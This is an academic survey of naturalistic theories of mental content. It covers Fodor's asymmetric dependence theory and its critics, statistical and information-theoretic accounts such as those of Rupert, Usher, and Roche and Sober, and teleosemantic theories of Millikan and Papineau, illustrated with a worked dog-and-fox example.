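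The condition also helps with unusual learning histories. Suppose Ada came to apply D to dogs only by way of observing foxes. On Prinz's theory, D would mean *fox* if a fox caused her to form it. On Fodor's theory, D can mean *dog*, provided the power of foxes to cause D now depends on the power of dogs to cause it.

### Electrodes and retinal patterns

Adams and Aizawa (1992), in *"X" means X*, argued that Fodor's conditions are both too strong and too weak. They are too strong if the representations in our heads don't meet them, and too weak if something could meet them and still not mean X. Fodor claimed only that his conditions are sufficient, so a single case of something meeting them without meaning X would refute him. If ordinary thoughts don't meet them, the theory could still be true, but it would not apply to those thoughts.

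Electrodes suggest that the conditions are too strong. A well-placed electrode would make the neurons in D fire whether or not dogs could. The electrode's power to do this therefore doesn't depend on the dogs' power, so D fails the second condition. Some drugs create the same problem. Presumably every other representation in the brain fails too, since enough current in the right place will set off any group of neurons. Adams and Aizawa raised a related difficulty, which they called the Pathologies Problem, in *Fodorian semantics, pathologies, and "Block's problem"* (1993). They held that it threatens Fodor's view, unlike the objection that Fodor called Block's Problem.

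A defender could answer that only causes that act through the senses count. This restriction is naturalistic, since a physiologist can say which signals come from the eyes and ears. But it also excludes Ada's worry about burglars and every other thought that leads to D, the very causes that led Fodor to reject ideal circumstances. If the defender instead excludes electrodes but keeps thoughts, we need a way to distinguish a thought from any other event in the brain, and the obvious difference is that thoughts have content.

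Fodor discussed a problem about retinal patterns, which do act through the senses. To simplify, suppose that dogs cause D by way of a single retinal pattern, P. If P no longer caused D, dogs would not cause D either. But if dogs came to look different and no longer produced P, P would still cause D. The law that dogs cause D depends on the law that P causes D, and not the other way round. Fodor's conditions therefore imply that D means the retinal pattern rather than dogs.

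Fodor replied that no single pattern plays this role, and that nobody could list all the patterns that do. Ada might tell that a dog is nearby from a bark, a smell in the hall, or a lead missing from its hook. What she can work out depends on what else she believes, so almost any stimulation might lead some suitably informed person to think of dogs. The list of stimulations would therefore be open-ended, and Fodor held that such a list can't be what a simple symbol means. Boghossian sees room for doubt about this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument. In *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenged both of Fodor's reasons for thinking that symbols don't mean sensory stimulations.

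Even if the reply shows that D doesn't mean a retinal pattern, it doesn't show that D means *dog*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if many patterns can cause D, there may be no basic law. A particular doggish look could cause D even if dogs no longer had that look, so its power to cause D doesn't depend on dogs' power to do so. Dogs' power doesn't depend on that look either, since they could still cause D by barking. Boghossian therefore takes Fodor to be comparing only distal causes, which excludes looks and barks. But excluding proximal causes from the start assumes an answer to the distality problem. It is also unclear which causes count as distal, since the light travelling from the dog to Ada's eye is outside her body too.

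Imagining that dogs looked different also causes trouble for the fox case. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that, in general, the mechanism behind the supposedly basic law has a part that plays no role in the mechanisms behind the other laws, so we can remove that part and leave those mechanisms working. For example, suppose that breeders had given every dog a green coat and an unfamiliar shape. Dogs might no longer cause D in Ada, but a fox at dusk would look as it does now and would still cause D. So the fox's power to cause D doesn't seem to depend on the dogs' power to do so.

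Fodor could say that a world of green dogs is too remote to matter. It does seem more remote than a world in which Ada has learned to recognise foxes, since a summer of practice is a smaller change than changing how every dog on earth looks. But Fodor needs a world in which *nothing* except dogs causes D. In that world, a question about Fido or a worry about burglars would never make Ada think of a dog. Her mind would be very different from the one she has, and such a world is not obviously closer than a world of green dogs.

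### Kinds that nobody can tell apart

Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that both pass for jade, and at one time nobody could tell them apart. Suppose that both caused a mental symbol "J". If either mineral lost its power to cause "J", the other would lose it too, because no one could respond to one and not the other. The dependence runs both ways, so on Fodor's conditions "J" means neither *jadeite* nor *nephrite*.

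The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the conditions also fail to give "J" the meaning *jade*, which would cover both minerals. If jade couldn't cause "J", neither mineral could. But if either mineral couldn't cause "J", it would no longer be a law that jade does. Because the dependence again runs both ways, the conditions don't give "J" any content, even though people had long been thinking about jade.

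A defender might reply that jadeite is not a rival to jade, because jadeite *is* jade. The second condition concerns only Ys that are not Xs, so on this reading the law about jadeite doesn't have to depend on the law about jade. This gives "J" the content *jade*, but it also undoes the solution to the disjunction problem. Dogs and foxes are all dogs-or-foxes, so on the same reading neither counts as a rival to *dog-or-fox*. The laws about the remaining causes, such as stuffed dogs, depend asymmetrically on the law about dogs-or-foxes, so D means *dog-or-fox* as well as *dog*. To exclude *dog-or-fox*, Fodor has to treat being a dog and being a dog-or-fox as rival properties, which makes jadeite a rival to jade too.

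Fodor has a better answer for lookalikes that nobody ever meets. The second condition covers only what *actually* causes a symbol. XYZ, the imaginary liquid that looks like water, has never caused anyone on Earth to think of water, so it can't prevent a thought from meaning *water*. This doesn't help with jade, because people came across both minerals. It doesn't help with undetached dog parts either, because they never occur without dogs. This case of the coextension problem has the same form as the jade case, except that chemistry can't tell dogs from their undetached parts.

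### Putnam's counterexamples

Putnam raised a different doubt, about what would be true if a causal link were missing. He wrote about words rather than mental symbols. For "cat" to mean *cat* and not *picture of a cat*, cats would still have to cause people to say "cat" even if pictures of cats didn't. But pictures of cats might not have this effect because most people had no idea what cats look like. In that case, cats wouldn't often have the effect either, and the dependence would run both ways.

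Putnam offered a reply on Fodor's behalf. If the law is only that cats *sometimes* cause people to say "cat", it could still hold in that situation, because a few biologists would recognize a cat. Almost anything sometimes causes any word, as when the sight of an apple makes someone mention dogs, but Fodor could say that such accidents are not laws. Putnam doubted whether the notion of a law is as free of content as Fodor supposed, but he let the reply stand for "cat".

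He thought the theory did much worse with defined words. Suppose someone coins "superbillionaire" for a person with at least a hundred billion dollars. There are five or six such people, they hide how rich they are, and neither they nor anyone close to them uses the word. Perhaps no superbillionaire has ever caused anyone to say "superbillionaire", but the word still refers to them.

The reply that superbillionaires *would* cause the word if people knew the relevant facts fails, because which facts are relevant depends on what the word means. Putnam thought Fodor's best reply was to exclude words that have definitions. But Putnam objected that we must first interpret the whole language to find out which words have definitions, whereas Fodor wanted to fix the reference of each word separately.

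This objection is weaker than it looks. Fodor was trying to say what gives a symbol its content, and a condition can fix that content even if we have to interpret someone before we can tell whether the condition holds. He also claimed to offer only a sufficient condition, so "superbillionaire" could get its meaning from simpler symbols to which the theory applies. He would then have to accept that there are simple symbols with no definitions. Putnam thought Fodor might appeal here to an innate language of thought in which every concept is already available, an idea Putnam found preposterous.

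Putnam's example of soldiers is harder to answer because "soldier" is such an ordinary word. Both real soldiers and people who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". Fodor's theory requires that real soldiers would still do this if pretenders didn't. But as long as "soldier" means *soldier*, pretenders will surely cause people to say the word. So the closest world in which pretenders don't is probably one in which "soldier" means something else, and in that world real soldiers don't cause people to say it either.

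Fodor could appeal to a world in which everyone can infallibly spot a pretender. Putnam replied that such a world is very remote, and that the knowledge involved presupposes an ability to refer. Even infallible detection might not be enough, because people who saw through a pretender would say, "That man is no soldier", and he would still have caused them to use the word.

Putnam also asked what we should imagine when Fodor tells us to suppose that cats don't cause people to say "cat". The supposition is easy to follow if it means that the word refers to something else, but Fodor can't rely on reference here because he is trying to explain what reference is.

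### What makes foxes depend on dogs?

Putnam's question also applies to Ada's thoughts. D is a pattern of neurochemical events, and many things should be able to cause such events. It would be surprising if foxes could cause D only because dogs could. The natural explanation is that D means *dog*, that Ada has some other way of representing foxes, and that she associates the two. But this explanation of the dependence relies on what her representations mean, which is what Fodor wanted to use the dependence to explain.

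The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this kind of objection to William Seager, Adams and Aizawa, Charles Wallis and Martha Gibson, who published their versions between 1993 and 1996. Seager, in *Fodor's Theory of Content*, says the theory's main task is to select the proper cause from a "sea of causal influences". The worry is that dependence can select that cause only if the meaning of D already puts the causes in the right order.

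The resemblance between foxes and dogs explains, without mentioning meaning, how a fox can cause D. At dusk both animals produce much the same retinal pattern, and the pattern causes D. But the resemblance doesn't explain why the fox's ability to cause D should depend on the dog's, as Fodor requires. The two animals share a route to D, and as in the case of the green dogs, foxes could still cause D when dogs no longer did.

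An example that Fodor used for words, given in Lancaster University's course notes *Fodor*, shows how easily a case of asymmetric dependence can rely on meaning. We can page John by calling out "John" only because "John" is his name, but it could be his name even if nobody ever paged anyone. This is a convincing case of asymmetric dependence, but paging depends on naming because the people who call out "John" know whom the name refers to.

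In *A Theory of Content*, Fodor replied to this sort of worry that people's policies for using words may create causal relations, which may then create meaning. On this view, the theory includes only the causal relations, and it doesn't matter what keeps them in place. This reply is reasonable for English if we already have an account of the thoughts behind the policies. It is less helpful for D, because Ada has no policy about when to produce a pattern of neural activity, and any such policy would need content of its own.

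Ted Warfield defended Fodor's theory against Adams and Aizawa in 1994, and they answered him the same year. One promising line of defence starts from Fodor's limited aim. As *Has content been naturalized?* explains, he wanted only a sufficient condition for a symbol to represent a property, stated in non-semantic terms and in a way that allows a thinker to have one contentful state without having any others. A chemist who says that being made of H2O is sufficient for being water doesn't also have to explain how the hydrogen and oxygen came together. Similarly, Fodor could say that *if* the laws about D depend on one another in the right way, then D means *dog*, and leave others to find out why the laws depend on one another that way.

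In general, then, someone who offers a sufficient condition doesn't have to explain why it holds. But this doesn't settle the matter for Fodor, for two reasons. First, the condition has to hold in the cases we want to understand. If the symbols of a merely possible creature met it, that would show that content *could* arise from causes, which might relieve Fodor's original worry about whether aboutness has a place in nature. But it wouldn't tell us how Ada's thoughts get their content. So *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* insists that we check whether the laws in actual cases have the dependence Fodor needs.

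Second, the condition must not hold *because* of the content. Suppose the organisers of a lottery print an accurate list of the winning tickets after the draw. Every ticket on the list has won, and we can say which tickets are on it without mentioning the draw, but being on the list doesn't make a ticket win. Similarly, if foxes' causing D depends on dogs' causing D only because D means *dog*, the dependence might be a perfectly reliable sign of what D means without giving D its meaning. Fodor doesn't have to describe the mechanism in full, but he does need some reason to think that a mechanism without content could produce the dependence.

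Learning is an obvious way to explain the dependence without mentioning content, but it yields a kind of dependence that Fodor's third condition excludes. Suppose that dogs reinforced a connection in Ada's brain when she was small, and that foxes can now cause D only because of that connection. This gives dogs the priority that Fodor wants, but only in how the links arose. Foxes might still cause D today even if dogs suddenly no longer did, just as the bell could still make Pavlov's dog salivate even if food no longer did.

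## Restricting the causes by strength or probability

Foxes can cause D, but most of the foxes that Ada meets make her think of foxes instead. Dogs cause D nearly every time. So perhaps a theorist can set aside Fodor's question of which causal links depend on which, and count how often each kind of thing causes D. On this view, D is about whatever has the strongest statistical tie to it.

Fodor's earlier argument about dogs-or-foxes doesn't rule this out. That argument concerns what was present when tokens of D occurred, and a disjunction always fits those tokens at least as well as either of its parts. If we instead consider what proportion of the animals caused D, the disjunction can do worse than one of its parts.

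### An example in numbers

In an invented example, Ada meets 100 dogs, 80 of which produce a doggish pattern on her retina. She also meets 200 foxes, 20 of which produce the same pattern. Every such pattern causes D, and nothing else does, so D occurs 100 times.

Pr(D given dog), the probability that D occurs when Ada meets a dog, runs forward from the cause to the state. Pr(dog given D), the probability that a dog is there when D occurs, runs backward.

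| Candidate content | Forward: Pr(D given candidate) | Backward: Pr(candidate given D) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| fox | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| dog-or-fox | 0.33 | 1 |
| retinal pattern | 1 | 1 |

The forward measure is higher for *dog* than for *dog-or-fox*, because the 180 other foxes didn't cause D. It is higher still for the retinal pattern, because every instance of the pattern caused D, whereas 20 dogs didn't. The backward measure is equal for *dog-or-fox* and the retinal pattern, and lower for *dog*. (Dretske required a backward measure of 1, since he held that a signal must make its content certain.) So neither measure selects *dog* from the whole list.

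### Rupert's success rates

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, built a theory on the forward direction. The extension of a term is the set of things it refers to, and Rupert's terms are symbols in a language of thought. He offers a principle for the simplest of them, those that have no other such terms as parts and whose reference doesn't depend on the thinker's intentions. If t is a natural kind term of this sort in a thinker S, then

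t refers to things of a natural kind K if and only if they cause t in S more efficiently than things of any other natural kind do.

Natural kinds are kinds like gold, water and tigers. Rupert counts any kind that a successful science finds useful, as long as the science doesn't explain things by appeal to thoughts or meanings. A kind's efficiency is its success rate:

success rate of K for t = (number of times Ks have caused S to token t) ÷ (number of times Ks have caused S to token any term at all).

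A dog that Ada passes without noticing therefore doesn't count. If every animal in the example made her think of something, the success rates for D are 0.8 for dogs and 0.1 for foxes, so D refers to dogs.

A cause's success rate differs from its share of the tokens. Rupert guesses that horses may cause only 5 per cent of his "horse" tokens, since most come from trains of thought or from other people's talk. But when a horse makes him think of anything, he nearly always tokens "horse", so the success rate of horses is probably above 99 per cent. Mistakes can therefore outnumber correct tokens. If Ada met 2,000 foxes and a tenth of them caused D, foxes would account for 200 tokens and dogs for only 80, but D would still refer to dogs.

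Success rates also deal with some causes that were problems for the earlier theories. They depend on what has actually happened, so an electrode that nobody ever puts into Ada's brain is irrelevant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Her heart contributes to every token of D, but it contributes equally to all her other thoughts, so its success rate for D is tiny. The same reasoning seems to exclude the Big Bang.

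Prinz had trouble explaining why a concept first caused by a monarch means *monarch* and not *butterfly*. Rupert answers the same kind of question about tigers. Mammals cause so many thoughts besides "tiger" that their success rate for "tiger" is much lower than that of tigers. His account can also handle jade, which left Fodor's symbol "J" without any content, because it lets a term refer to two kinds if their success rates are roughly equal and every other kind's is well below theirs.

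However, a familiar question about a thing can cause thoughts of it more reliably than the thing itself does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child who has often heard "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" and always thinks of pigs, but who often fails to recognise a real pig, so the question has a higher success rate than pigs do. Rupert may be able to exclude questions, since he only uses kinds from sciences that don't deal with meaning, but it is less clear that he can exclude the sounds that make them up.

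### Usher's and Eliasmith's measures

Marius Usher's theory, from *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), uses mutual information, a measure of how much the occurrence of one thing changes the probability of another. For a state R and a thing S, it is

MI(R; S) = log [Pr(R given S) ÷ Pr(R)].

A state R represents S if R has more mutual information with S than with any other thing, and S has more mutual information with R than with any other representation. As Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, explain, these two conditions reduce to comparisons of probabilities:

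1. Pr(R given S) is greater than Pr(R given S*), for every other thing S*; and
2. Pr(S given R) is greater than Pr(S given R*), for every other representation R*.

The second condition separates D from a state that responds to mammals in general. Dogs sometimes cause that state too, but D is better evidence of a dog.

To apply the formula to Ada, we need to know how often D occurs overall. Suppose she also meets 300 cats, and none of them causes D. Then D occurs in 100 of 600 encounters. With base-2 logarithms, D has 2.26 bits of mutual information with dogs, 1 bit with dogs-or-foxes, and 2.58 bits with the retinal pattern. The order is the same as on the forward measure because dividing by Pr(D) affects every candidate equally.

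Eliasmith (2005) calls his version the statistical dependence hypothesis. In an earlier statement, quoted by Artiga and Sebastián, a neural state's content is fixed by "the causally related set that has the highest statistical dependence" with it under all stimulus conditions. Eliasmith considers this dependence from two perspectives. An observer who presents a stimulus and records the response uses Pr(R given S), while the animal, which has access only to the response, is described by Pr(S given R).

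Usher (2004) argues in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* that such theories have the advantage of allowing for error without malfunction. Brains are noisy, and a noisy system that sorts things into categories will sometimes classify a fox as a dog even when it is working normally.

But the probabilities depend on which encounters we count. If Ada meets most of her foxes at dusk, foxes will cause D more often than if she meets them at noon. Usher replies that only the ranking of the probabilities matters, and that neuroscientists use a neutral context, in which circumstances that favour one candidate balance those that favour another. This is sensible for an experiment, but a theory of content also needs an account of what makes a context neutral, and that is close to the old problem of defining normal conditions.

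The period over which we count causes also matters. Usher describes monkeys that learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then had to attend to other features. Some neurons that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs, and Usher holds that they now represent long-legged animals. A lifetime tally like Rupert's would take longer to reflect the change, because it would still include the old encounters with cats.

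Artiga and Sebastián object that these theories allow some frequent errors but exclude others. Drone flies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. Suppose that bees and drone flies each trigger a predator's state in 60 per cent of encounters. Neither insect has the higher forward probability, so the state doesn't meet Usher's condition for representing bees. If bees evolved to look a little less like typical bees, the state would represent drone flies. It would then be hard to understand why the predator avoids drone flies, which are good to eat. Rupert's allowance for ties doesn't help, because it would make the state refer to both insects, and the predator would never be wrong about either.

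They add that content should not depend on how common things are, because then we could change what an animal represents by killing some bees. This seems to me a weaker objection to the forward measure, since killing half the bees doesn't change the proportion of bees that trigger the state. The mimicry example doesn't depend on this objection.

Usher's second condition creates a separate problem. Suppose that one of Ada's states responds to the look of dogs and another to their barking. At most one of them can meet the condition, because it has to be better evidence of dogs than the other. If they are equally good evidence, neither meets it. Artiga and Sebastián make this objection about visual and auditory networks that both track a moving object, which psychologists consider a normal and useful arrangement.

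### Why no simple measure solves both problems

All of these measures have trouble with the retinal pattern. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Disjunction and distality*, examined whether the trouble is general. They considered theories they called purely probabilistic, which use only a list of candidate causes and the probabilities connecting them with the state.

They began with eight theories, two of which are equivalent. Each gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a state to have a certain content. In the table, C is the candidate content and D is the occurrence of the state.

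| D means C if and only if | Disjunction test | Distality test |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(C given D) = 1 | fails | fails |
| Pr(D given C) = 1 | passes | fails |
| D raises the probability of C (or, equivalently, C raises that of D) | passes | fails |
| Pr(C given D) is higher than for any rival | fails | passes |
| Pr(D given C) is higher than for any rival | passes | fails |
| D raises the probability of C by more than that of any rival | passes | fails |
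| C raises the probability of D by more than any rival does | passes | fails |

The tests are lenient. The disjunction test, for example, assumes that D means *dog*, *fox* or *dog-or-fox*, that nothing is both a dog and a fox, that it isn't certain that one or the other is present, and that D sometimes occurs with each. A theory passes if it selects *dog* alone on at least one assignment of probabilities that fits these assumptions. Roche and Sober therefore give a theory little credit for passing but regard failure as fatal.

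The distality test uses a causal chain, such as one from a dog's mother to the dog, then to the retinal pattern, then to D. Each link raises the probability of all the later ones. Each link also "screens off" the earlier ones, so once we know whether the retinal pattern occurred, learning whether a dog was there doesn't change the probability of D. A theory passes if, on some assignment of probabilities that fits these assumptions, it selects the dog rather than the mother or the pattern.

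It is easy to see why the forward measures fail. Because the dog affects D only through the pattern,

Pr(D given dog) = Pr(pattern given dog) × Pr(D given pattern) + Pr(no pattern given dog) × Pr(D given no pattern).

For Ada, the dog's forward probability is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The result is always a weighted average of Pr(D given pattern) and Pr(D given no pattern). Since the first is larger, the dog can never have a higher forward probability than the pattern. The proof also covers Usher's pair of conditions, since a state must meet both.

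Only the highest backward probability can pass the distality test, and it does so only if D occurs more often with a dog and no pattern than with the pattern and no dog. In the case Roche and Sober constructed, the middle link has a backward probability of 0.676, compared with 0.637 for the earlier link and 0.632 for the later one. But this measure always fails the disjunction test, for the reason Fodor gave.

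A referee suggested to Roche and Sober that, because dogs produce many different retinal patterns, *dog* could have a higher backward probability than any single pattern. They replied that the disjunction of all the patterns might still have a higher backward probability than *dog*. Fodor met the same difficulty by denying that a simple symbol could mean an open-ended disjunction, but that is a further claim about content that doesn't follow from the probabilities alone.

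Combining the conditions doesn't help either. The seven distinct conditions form 120 groups of two or more, and a theory could require either every condition in a group or at least one of them. Roche and Sober proved that none of the resulting 240 hybrids passes both tests.

They then discussed three ways to avoid the problem. One is to claim only a sufficient condition or only a necessary one. A merely sufficient condition can't exclude any candidate, so it fails both tests. The merely necessary versions pass and fail the same tests as the originals.

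Another proposal is to replace these measures with the correlation coefficient, or with mutual information averaged over all the possibilities. Both pass the disjunction test but fail the distality test. Averaged mutual information fails it because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. If each link in a causal chain depends only on the one before it, the end of the chain can't carry more information about an early link than about a later one.

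Roche and Sober found it more promising to change the measure of how much D raises the probability of a candidate. The usual measure is the difference Pr(C given D) − Pr(C). If we square both probabilities before subtracting, the theory that compares these amounts passes both tests. They admit that the squares look arbitrary. The new theory also fails a stricter disjunction test, which adds the natural assumption that dogs and foxes each make D more likely.

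The unsquared difference also fails the stricter test. With 300 cats in the example, D raises the probability of *dog* by 0.63 and that of *dog-or-fox* by 0.50. With 1,700 cats, the figures are 0.75 and 0.85, so the disjunction has the larger rise. The rise for *dog-or-fox* is the sum of the rises for *dog* and *fox*, so it is smaller than the rise for *dog* only when the rise for *fox* is negative. This happens when Ada has met few cats, because a fox then makes D less likely than average. It would be odd if D stopped meaning *dog* because Ada had met more cats.

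Passing the original tests also gives little reason to expect the theory to work in ordinary cases. With 300 cats, the squared measure gives 0.97 for the retinal pattern, 0.75 for *dog-or-fox* and 0.61 for *dog*, which is the reverse of the correct order. Roche and Sober don't recommend the theory, but they think philosophers should no more abandon the research programme of purely probabilistic theories over a few failures than biologists should abandon explanations by natural selection.

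*Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass 2020) uses related tools in a theory meant to solve the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction. Information theorists usually define the surprise of an event as the logarithm of 1 divided by its probability. On that definition, the amount by which D reduces the surprise of a dog equals Usher's mutual information, so a theory that compared those amounts would still rank the retinal pattern above the dog.

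Information theory assumes that its sources are ergodic, which means roughly that any long enough sample has the same statistics as the whole. Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, argues that failures of this assumption could explain misrepresentation. For Ada, the idea might be that D gets its content from correlations that don't hold in the woods at dusk. But we would still need to say why those correlations should fix what D means in the woods, which is the question Fodor put to Stampe.

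### Does the limit to natural kinds beg the question?

Rupert's theory uses a list of natural kinds as well as probabilities, so Roche and Sober's result doesn't refute it. But the result does mean that the list must rule out the unwanted causes that the probabilities can't.

The list is needed to exclude rivals besides the retinal pattern. The forward measure excludes *dog-or-fox* by itself, but it favors narrow classes. For example, the dogs and foxes that Ada saw from an angle and in a light that made them look like typical dogs form a class with a success rate of about 1, which is higher than the rate for dogs. Some such class will nearly always have a higher rate than the kind we want. Undetached dog parts would have the same success rate as dogs, since Ada never meets one without the other. Rupert can exclude these rivals only by saying that they are not natural kinds.

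His main reason for the limit comes from the aim of the project. A naturalist starts with a list of mental symbols and a list of the kinds that the natural sciences recognise, and looks for a relation between them that could be reference. The second list does not include the class of horses together with cows on dark nights, or the class of solid objects that have shattered a car windscreen, although we can define the latter in purely physical terms. The argument seems fair to me, because we can draw up the list of kinds without consulting Ada's thoughts, and the same list applies to every thinker.

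Rupert also argues that psychologists explain more when they assume that natural kind terms refer to uniform kinds. Here he appeals to reference only as a reason for accepting the limit, so the limit itself can still be naturalistic.

Rupert's principle covers only natural kind terms, but Ada can think about chairs, leads and soldiers as well as dogs. This restriction makes it harder to keep content out of the theory. If D counts as a natural kind term because it refers to a natural kind, the theory presupposes what it should explain. Rupert cites evidence that children of four or five treat words for natural kinds differently from words for artefacts. But he expects his principle to apply mainly to terms that appear in the first two or three years, such as an infant's term for objects in general. For these, he simply assumes that natural kind terms form a separate class.

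The list may be too long even for dogs. Suppose 50 of Ada's 100 dogs were Labradors, and all 50 caused D, but only 30 of the other dogs did. The success rates are then 1 for Labradors and 0.6 for other dogs, so D refers to Labradors if breeds are natural kinds. Rupert considers a similar case and says a further principle could appeal to the thinker's intention to refer to one kind that includes all her samples. That intention would need content, which would have to come from simpler terms whose reference had already been fixed by success rates.

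The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that retinal projections may also not be natural kinds, in which case the theory excludes them. Artiga and Sebastián reply that the theory faces a problem either way. If photons or early visual states are natural kinds, the distality problem remains. If they aren't, the theory implies that no thought to which it applies could be about them, although people do think about such things. Rupert's broad definition of natural kinds makes the first option more likely, since physiologists surely find patterns of retinal activity useful. A defender who denies that these patterns are natural kinds needs a reason from physiology, and can't appeal to the fact that Ada is thinking about the dog.

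Eliasmith tries to exclude the brain's own intermediate states more directly, by requiring that no computation inside the system connect the thing represented with the state that represents it. Artiga and Sebastián reply that many theorists define computations as operations on representations, so we may have to know which states are representations before we can apply the rule. The rule also does not exclude causes outside the brain, such as the light travelling to Ada's eye.

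## Restricting the causes by biological or learned function

Suppose that some neurons in a rabbit fire a hundred times in its life, and each time the rabbit freezes. On ninety occasions the cause is a bush or a shadow. On the other ten it is a dog, which fails to spot the rabbit because the rabbit keeps still. Bushes and shadows cause most of the firings, but it is the dogs that explain why rabbits have such neurons.

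Teleological theories of content, also known as teleosemantics, build on this difference. They hold that a state's content depends on its function. Roughly, a state's function is what earlier states of its kind did that explains why such states still exist. Stampe had already appealed to functions, but a thermometer gets its function from people, and a causal theorist needs functions that nobody assigned.

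### Functions that nobody assigned

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Biologists count pumping as the heart's function and the noise as a by-product. According to the selected-effects theory of function, this is because animals have hearts today as a result of their ancestors' hearts pumping blood, and the noise played no part in preserving hearts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes a more exact definition from the philosopher Karen Neander. An item's function is to do what items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, directly or through relatives) and that caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the item.

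An organ's function therefore depends on its history rather than on what it can do now. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. A function also doesn't require frequent success. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilising an egg is still their function. By "malfunction", defenders of these theories mean only that an item isn't doing what earlier items of its type were selected for doing, which implies nothing about what ought to happen.

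If Ada's neural pattern D has the function of occurring when a dog is present, it keeps that function on the evening when a fox causes it. The token is then an error, and we can explain why without listing normal conditions or mentioning anyone's intentions. LSD and electrodes are also excluded from what D represents, because nobody's ancestors benefited from the states they cause.

### Dogs, look-alikes or predators?

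The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a population of rabbits. A mutation gives a few of them neurons that fire, more or less reliably, in the presence of dogs and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs are less likely to detect a rabbit that freezes, so the rabbits with these neurons leave more offspring. The offspring inherit the neurons, which in time spread through the population. This process involves only variation, inheritance and differences in survival, so it seems to give the neurons the function of detecting dogs without depending on any mind.

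Fodor objected that the same history supports a different description. Rabbits that froze at things that looked like dogs also survived better than rabbits that didn't, because most of those things were dogs. So we could say that the neurons have the function of detecting dog look-alikes, in which case a rabbit that freezes at a stuffed dog makes no mistake. Natural selection can't favor one description over the other, because it doesn't act for reasons. A person does, and so can choose a card because it is the ace of spades and not because it is creased, even if the ace is the only creased card. If the function depends on which description a biologist prefers, the content of the rabbit's state depends on the content of the biologist's mental state.

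The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), answers part of this charge. He described a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through layers of holes, so that only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls are all green. There is selection *of* green balls because they get through, but selection *for* being small because their size lets them through. A small red ball would also have fallen through, while a large green one would have stuck. This difference is causal and doesn't depend on how anyone describes the balls. There can therefore be selection for one property and not another, even if the two always occur together in the toy.

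Colour made no difference to which balls fell, but the look and the dog both made a difference to the rabbits. The look caused the neurons to fire, so they wouldn't have detected dogs that looked different. The dog would have eaten a rabbit that kept moving, but freezing would have been useless if dogs had eaten only grass. Neander described a similar chain in a population of antelopes. A change in their haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen, which let them graze on higher ground, which improved their diet and so their health. All of these effects contributed to selection, so there was selection for each of them.

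Millikan and Neander replied to Fodor in the 1990s that the best explanation of the rabbits' success mentions dogs. A dog look-alike doesn't prey on rabbits, so freezing at it brings no benefit. But Nicholas Agar pointed out that the best explanation might instead mention predators with certain characteristics, since dogs mattered only because they ate rabbits. In the original puzzle, this oddly implies that a rabbit whose "dog" neurons fire at a fox is correct, if foxes also ate rabbits that kept moving.

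The notion of function doesn't presuppose content, at least if "selection for" means what it does in Sober's toy example. But several properties made a difference in the selection history, and a theorist needs a rule for choosing among them. Undetached dog parts pose a harder problem still, because they can't be varied without also varying the dogs.

### Content as the condition for success

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan chooses among the causes by looking at how the animal uses the state. On her view, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, two systems that selection or learning has shaped to work together. In the rabbit, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that makes it freeze. The consumer's function is presumably to keep predators from catching the rabbit. The state represents what it had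 to correspond to for freezing to work on the past occasions when it did, which is a nearby predator.

Millikan calls this a "Normal" condition, capitalized because it need not be usual. It held on the occasions that explain the consumer's survival, so the ninety bushes and shadows don't count. Her theory therefore doesn't require, as Dretske's does, that a signal make its content certain. It also covers new messages, because content depends on a rule that applies to a whole set of signals. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where nectar is, and the direction and length of one part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the food. If a bee dances a combination that no bee has danced before, the rule still gives it a content.

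Success usually depends on much more than the presence of a predator. The rabbit also needed oxygen and gravity, but some interpreters exclude these because they were just as necessary when the neurons weren't firing. Other conditions are harder to exclude. Freezing helps only if no hawk is overhead, so perhaps the state means *predator, with no hawk overhead*. Neander raised this kind of objection using frogs. Millikan answered that the producer can't have the function of tracking such a specific condition unless its inputs carry information about it. A doggish look carries information about predators but not about hawks. Millikan's answer is reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on what the visual system can respond to, and the visual system responds to predators only through their appearance.

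David Papineau developed another theory based on use, and he states its general form in *Teleosemantics* (2016). Suppose a system responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the system's function is to bring about an end E. Then R represents C if C is the condition that ensures that B brings about E. Papineau stresses that the theory doesn't start from the causes of R and then narrow them down. If a vervet monkey's alarm call makes other monkeys look up and so escape eagles, the call means *eagle*, even if most calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes.

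Every function eventually serves survival and reproduction, so Papineau needs to stop the content of every state from becoming *something that helps me reproduce*. He appeals to specific functions, an idea he takes from Neander. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, because a heart that pumps blood has done its job even if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates. Similarly, a desire for water has done its job once water gets into the body, even if the stomach isn't working.

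Papineau's account of desire improves on Russell's, which implies, as Wittgenstein objected, that someone who stops looking for an apple because of a punch in the stomach wanted the punch. On Papineau's account, a desire is for the effect that led selection or learning to favour it, and the desire for an apple wasn't favoured because it led to punches. Critics point out that some desires, such as a desire to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia, have no history of success. Papineau could reply that people build new desires from concepts that got their content in older ones.

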